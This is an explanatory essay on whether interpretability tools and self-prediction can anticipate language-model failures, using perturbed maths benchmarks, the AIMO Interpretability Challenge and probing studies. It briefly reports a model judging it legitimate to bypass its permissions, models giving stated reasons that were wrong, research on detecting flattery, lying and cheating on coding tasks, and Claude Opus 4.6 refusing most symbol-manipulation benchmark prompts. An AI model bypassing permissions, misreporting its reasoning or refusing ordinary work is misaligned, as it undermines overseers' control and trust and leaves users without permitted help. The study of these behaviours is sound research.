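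Anthropic uses these tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. These reports have claimed, for example, that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it considered bypassing them illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in the reports do not show what a careful reader could have concluded from the conversation alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

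A tool that cannot identify the right explanation might still help researchers find one to test. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning that language long before the answer began. This led them to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

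Karvonen and colleagues asked whether the tool had been necessary. They described the language switching, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The faulty data were among the first three suggestions in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. Results were similar for three other published cases. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, the tool probably helped in the Russian case by making one plausible idea stand out, and finding the training data confirmed it.

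### Training models to predict their own answers

Asking a model for its reasons takes less work than using any of these tools, but CHIVE also found natural cases where the stated reasons were wrong. In one, Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

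The researchers therefore used CHIVE's results to train models to predict their own behaviour. After one of its own answers, a model saw a claim about an edit and had to reply "yes" or "no". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions from Opus's investigations. They also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on about 40,000 questions from its investigations of itself, so that any improvement could not be due to a stronger investigator.

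They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not included. In one set, the user gave an opinion on whether somebody had behaved badly. In the other, a remark or mark pointed to one answer to an exam question. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer, and guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies below are calculated from the study's error rates.

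| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B replied "yes" to almost every question and Qwen3.5-397B mostly replied "no". Training helped in all four cases, but Qwen3.5-397B still missed 89% of the times the user's opinion had changed its answer. On new CHIVE claims, including some from simulated safety tests unlike the training conversations, both models' AUROCs were within 0.03 of Opus's.

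It would be more useful if models could explain a mistake without someone first suggesting the cause. When the researchers trained the models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had found that models' explanations do help others predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the tasks, since that study asked about classifications of tabular data, while CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

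Better predictions also do not prove self-knowledge, because a model might learn from thousands of examples what models like it tend to do, without any access to its own workings that outsiders lack. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, then did the same with examples of Llama's behaviour. If the models had such access, each should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Neither did, so the improvement probably came from the examples.

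*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reached a different conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role called the observer, using CHIVE's method for part of the training. They tested whether the observer could detect faults such as flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

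This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of self-knowledge. Another outside model, with none of this training, scored 0.828 from reading the conversations alone, so the two trained outsiders were weak baselines. The observer's lead over the best outsider is about 0.08, which is still substantial. The task also differed from CHIVE, because most of the questions were about what the model had already done, while CHIVE's questions are about what it would do if the prompt changed. A model could have some special access to its past behavior and still predict the effect of an edit no better than an outsider.

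## Competition mathematics problems with changed details

Mathematics problems are convenient for testing edits to a prompt because a program can calculate the right answer to each version. Suppose a model correctly solves this problem: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks double Friday's number. How many kiwis does he have? The total is three times Friday's number plus Saturday's, or 3 × 44 + 58 = 190. A model that used this method should still answer correctly after nearly all of the changes below.

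| Change | New version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Sophia picks 44 lemons on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. | 190 |
| Numbers | Oliver picks 30 on Friday and 41 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. | 3 × 30 + 41 = 131 |
| Wording | Oliver's Sunday harvest is twice his Friday harvest of 44 kiwis. He picks another 58 on Saturday. | 190 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus: "Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average." | 190 |
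| Contradiction | The original, plus: "He picked 60 kiwis on Sunday." | None |

A good answer would point out the contradiction, because it breaks the problem's logic. The other changes preserve that logic, and a model that fails on them may have memorised the original answer or learned to use every number in the problem. It may also have made a simple arithmetic error, so researchers try many versions before they draw a conclusion.

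### School problems in 2024

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, which they gave to 25 models.

Scores varied between versions, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

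Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy the most. In the kiwi problem, OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, and by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Llama3-8B did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

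Their results do not justify such a broad conclusion. The ICLR blogpost *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many evaluations lack basic statistics, and uses the paper as a case study. If a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, its score on 100 questions will typically vary by about 4 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, and the best of 50 such tests will usually beat the worst by about 18. The variation is smaller if the model always gets certain questions right and always gets others wrong, but gaps of 12 and 15 points are still weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

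The new problems may also have been harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers close to the original ranges and checked that models could handle the arithmetic, but the numbers in their main dataset tend to be larger than those in the original problems.

Chance can't easily explain the harm from irrelevant sentences. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared misleading clauses with filler of the same length. When models wrote out their reasoning, filler containing the same number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, about half as much as the misleading clause. Filler without digits had no detectable effect, so the extra length was not the problem. Both the unused number and the clause's apparent meaning misled the models. This is a weakness, but a pupil who has learned that school problems rarely contain useless facts might make the same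 mistake.

People still often cite the 2024 results, as the forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out, but they describe the models of that time.

### Looking for the hardest versions

Random changes can miss the versions that cause a model to fail. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, therefore searched for them, using a measure of how unusual a model's response is. They collected 200 correct responses to versions of the same problem and averaged the activations for each response in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then measured how far a new response was from this group. With only one activation, the measure would be

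distance = (new value − average value)² ÷ variance of the correct responses.

If correct responses average 10 with a variance of 4, a response at 12 has a distance of 1 and a response at 16 has a distance of 9. The full measure also accounts for activations that tend to rise and fall together.

The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 versions with the largest distances, and repeats this 15 times. The versions it found were considerably harder than those produced by the same number of random changes. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on versions from the search than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower on random ones. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% on versions from the search.

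This is a useful result for an internal measure, because random testing would have made these models look more reliable than they were. But a search guided by the text alone might work almost as well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activation distance predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80 on three collections of problems. A much simpler measure, which counts how many words or word pieces differ between the response and the most similar correct one, scored 0.70 to 0.78.

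The hard versions were also more useful for training than the easy ones. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on versions it had got wrong, then tested it on templates not seen in training. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third.

The models in this study were all older and openly available. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) tested stronger ones on altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Across 13 changes to how the text was presented, average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and a refusal doesn't show that its mathematics is fragile.

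Some text layouts still led to low scores. With the text in a horizontal "snake" pattern, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen3 scored 16%. When the pattern ran vertically, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to nearly 1%. These layouts test both reading scrambled text and solving the problem. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested, so even the small average drops may be out of date.

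### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a 2026 competition to test whether tools that examine a model's internals can predict which problems it will still answer correctly after such changes. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a separate contest in which AI systems solve very hard problems. The models examined in the challenge include AIMO's best entries.

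The organisers planned to use 180 problems from AIMO, AIME and the Japanese Mathematical Olympiad. Half would be new, so that no model could have memorised them from the internet. Mathematicians write each problem as a template, along with a program that calculates the answer. One geometry template leaves the lengths of a triangle's three sides blank, and its seven-step program finds the answer for any lengths that meet the stated conditions.

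Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a kind of change. The changes include new names, new wording, irrelevant information, typing errors and a different setting for the same mathematics. Experts also make edits that exploit unstated assumptions, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution. Entrants must then predict one of two labels:

- 0, if the model gets a majority of the changed versions wrong;
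- 1, otherwise.

A model that fails on four of ten versions of a problem would count as robust, although the organisers planned to leave out unclear cases. The main score is the share of correct predictions. Of the 180 problems, 150 are for developing methods and 30 are for a hidden test. The organisers expected at least eight models to give about 1,200 pairs of problem and model for development and 240 for the test.

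Entrants may use a model's weights, activations and word probabilities, or only its outputs. Their programs run on the organisers' computers without internet access, with an hour per problem on eight graphics processors. The rules seem to allow a program to write its own versions of the problem, run the model on them and count the failures. This would be the natural baseline for any method that uses activations.

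Štefánik and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. They selected these examples to show that the templates can disrupt strong models, so the figures are not typical rates. If each figure comes from ten attempts, as the round percentages suggest, a drop from six correct answers to three could easily be chance.

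### What the starting scores establish

The organisers tested two simple methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One was a probe trained on the model's activations at the last word of the problem, and the other used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned. The organisers divided their examples into ten parts and tested each method on each part after training it on the other nine.

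| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe | 58.37% ± 7.5 |
| Confidence signal | 69.23% ± 10.13 |

Given the margins, the probe scores between about 51% and 66%, so it may be hardly better than guessing. The confidence signal's range, about 59% to 79%, overlaps with the probe's, so the test does not establish which method is better. The scores are the best that the organisers got from several types of classifier, and the probe reads whichever layer worked best. Picking the best of many results usually makes a method look better than it is. The results may not carry over to other models.

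The official data don't allow a much more precise test. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a November paper on the challenge, reports 71 labelled examples covering 36 problems, far fewer than the planned 1,200. If the labels were evenly split, a guesser's score would typically differ from 50% by about 6 points, so 58% would not be surprising.

The same paper found a more serious flaw, as the labels agreed in all 20 cases where two of the four open models it examined had labels for the same problem. This suggests that robustness depends more on the problem than on the model. The challenge's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, presents the task as telling robust models from "spurious" ones, but a program could score well on these examples by recognising fragile problems, without examining the model being judged. The predictor in *Easy to Solve, Hard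 to Break?* uses the length of a reference model's reasoning and no robustness labels, and it beat constant guesses and methods that read only the problem's text.

Most of the labels depended on how the model handled a contradiction added to the problem. In the kiwi problem, a model would fail if it answered 190 without noticing that Sunday's number could not be both 88 and 60, even though it might have used a sound method on the original problem. These labels therefore partly measure whether models notice impossible problems, which is different from whether they relied on a shortcut. In another collection, most labels depended on moving the problem to a new setting, and predictors trained on that collection did not work on the challenge's labels.

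The organisers planned to publish the final results on 1 December 2026 and to hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December. No results seem to have appeared by 5 December, so it isn't yet known whether any entrant did clearly better than the starting methods.

### A warning without an explanation

The confidence method comes from Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. One measure of its uncertainty is

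entropy = −(sum over words of probability × logarithm of probability).

The entropy is 0.69 if two words have a probability of 50% each, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. The researchers recorded entropy and other measures throughout the reasoning, then summarised each by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these summaries whether the final answer was right.

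On school arithmetic, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807 for five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Using only the first 300 tokens of the reasoning, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.801, so a system could stop a doubtful attempt early and start again. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct reasoning than in incorrect. On small logic puzzles, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.519, which is close to guessing, to 0.799.

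How the confidence signal is calculated also matters. Mondorf and colleagues found that two measures computed over the whole response, perplexity and self-certainty, had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B.

A low-confidence signal can prompt a user to check an answer, but it doesn't identify the cause. The same score could result from a hard calculation, an unfamiliar phrase or an irrelevant count of five kiwis. A model that has learned to always subtract such numbers might do so with complete confidence, so the user would get no warning.

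Uncertainty scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the problem. *U-Space* (2026) kept a question and its answer fixed but inserted longer and longer stretches of counting where the reasoning would normally go. The model still ranked that answer highest, yet the scores changed as the counting grew longer. Some rose while others fell because they combined the word probabilities differently. A changed score therefore does not always mean that the model has become less likely to be right.

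### Checking whether a model uses its usual method

The strongest evidence for predicting failures from a model's internals comes from tasks simpler than olympiad mathematics. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could use a mechanism that produces correct answers on familiar prompts to predict which answers would be correct on unfamiliar ones. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B.

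In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. For an item at $8 and limits of $5 and $10, a sound method checks that 8 is above 5 and below 10, then answers "yes". The researchers used familiar prompts to find the part of the activations that stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

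1. The model processes a new prompt, and a program records the stored result.
2. The program copies that result into the same place while the model processes several familiar prompts.
3. It counts how often the model gives the answer that a sound method would produce from the copied result.

If 9 of 10 familiar prompts give the expected answer, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. If few do, the model has probably not computed the intermediate result in its usual way. Using varied familiar prompts makes the score less likely to depend on an unrelated feature of one of them.

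The researchers tried ten changes across five tasks, chosen because they made the model less accurate. For four of the ten cases, the table gives AUROCs for predicting whether an answer was right. For confidence, it shows the best of several versions.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
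| Working out which person a sentence refers to, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This is evidence that internal tools can provide information that a confidence score doesn't. The method would be most useful when there is no answer key, because an engineer with a key could check the answers directly.

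However, the method depends on knowing how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took their descriptions of the mechanisms from earlier research. The method's advantage was small on exam questions about law and algebra, which share little beyond their multiple-choice format. Nobody has a comparable description of how a model solves a new olympiad problem, so it is unclear how an entrant to the AIMO challenge could use the method.

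Probes are less dependable than their scores on familiar data suggest, because a probe is itself a trained classifier and can also fail under distribution shift. On the price task, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.955 on familiar prompts to 0.627 after the currency sign changed, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, and they did not fully solve the problems with multi-turn conversations.

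### Patterns that predict a rule without causing it

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations should make predictions that could help researchers anticipate failures existing tests miss. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether this is possible, using 270 small networks that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid.

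Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to match. The training data contained no strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "())(", whose first three symbols include two closing brackets but only one opening bracket.

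All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they gave different answers on the new ones. Some followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few relied only on the first symbol, which they had not done on familiar strings. The researchers examined the networks' attention heads using only familiar strings. In some networks, a head's attention distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Those networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings.

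Li and colleagues next forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removes the pattern. This made the nesting rule less accurate on new strings in networks with one type of head, as expected if the head helped to apply the rule, but more accurate in networks with another type. The second type of head had therefore been interfering with the rule it predicted. Its presence was a useful sign of what the network had learned, but it was not the cause of the network's answers.

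The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). An engineer who switched off a component and saw no change in an ordinary test could wrongly conclude that the component did not matter.

The prediction also held for 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb ("does" or "do") gave the same result as moving the main one. Models with an attention head that focused on the main verb usually moved that verb in new sentences where the two rules gave different results. Removing this head's attention pattern had almost no effect on their behaviour.

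Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role gave the most reliable predictions. Li and colleagues found that a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues looked for patterns that distinguish many models trained on the same task. To learn what such a pattern meant, Li and colleagues needed a large population of models and new inputs that revealed each model's rule. An engineer working with a real model may not know which rules to compare.
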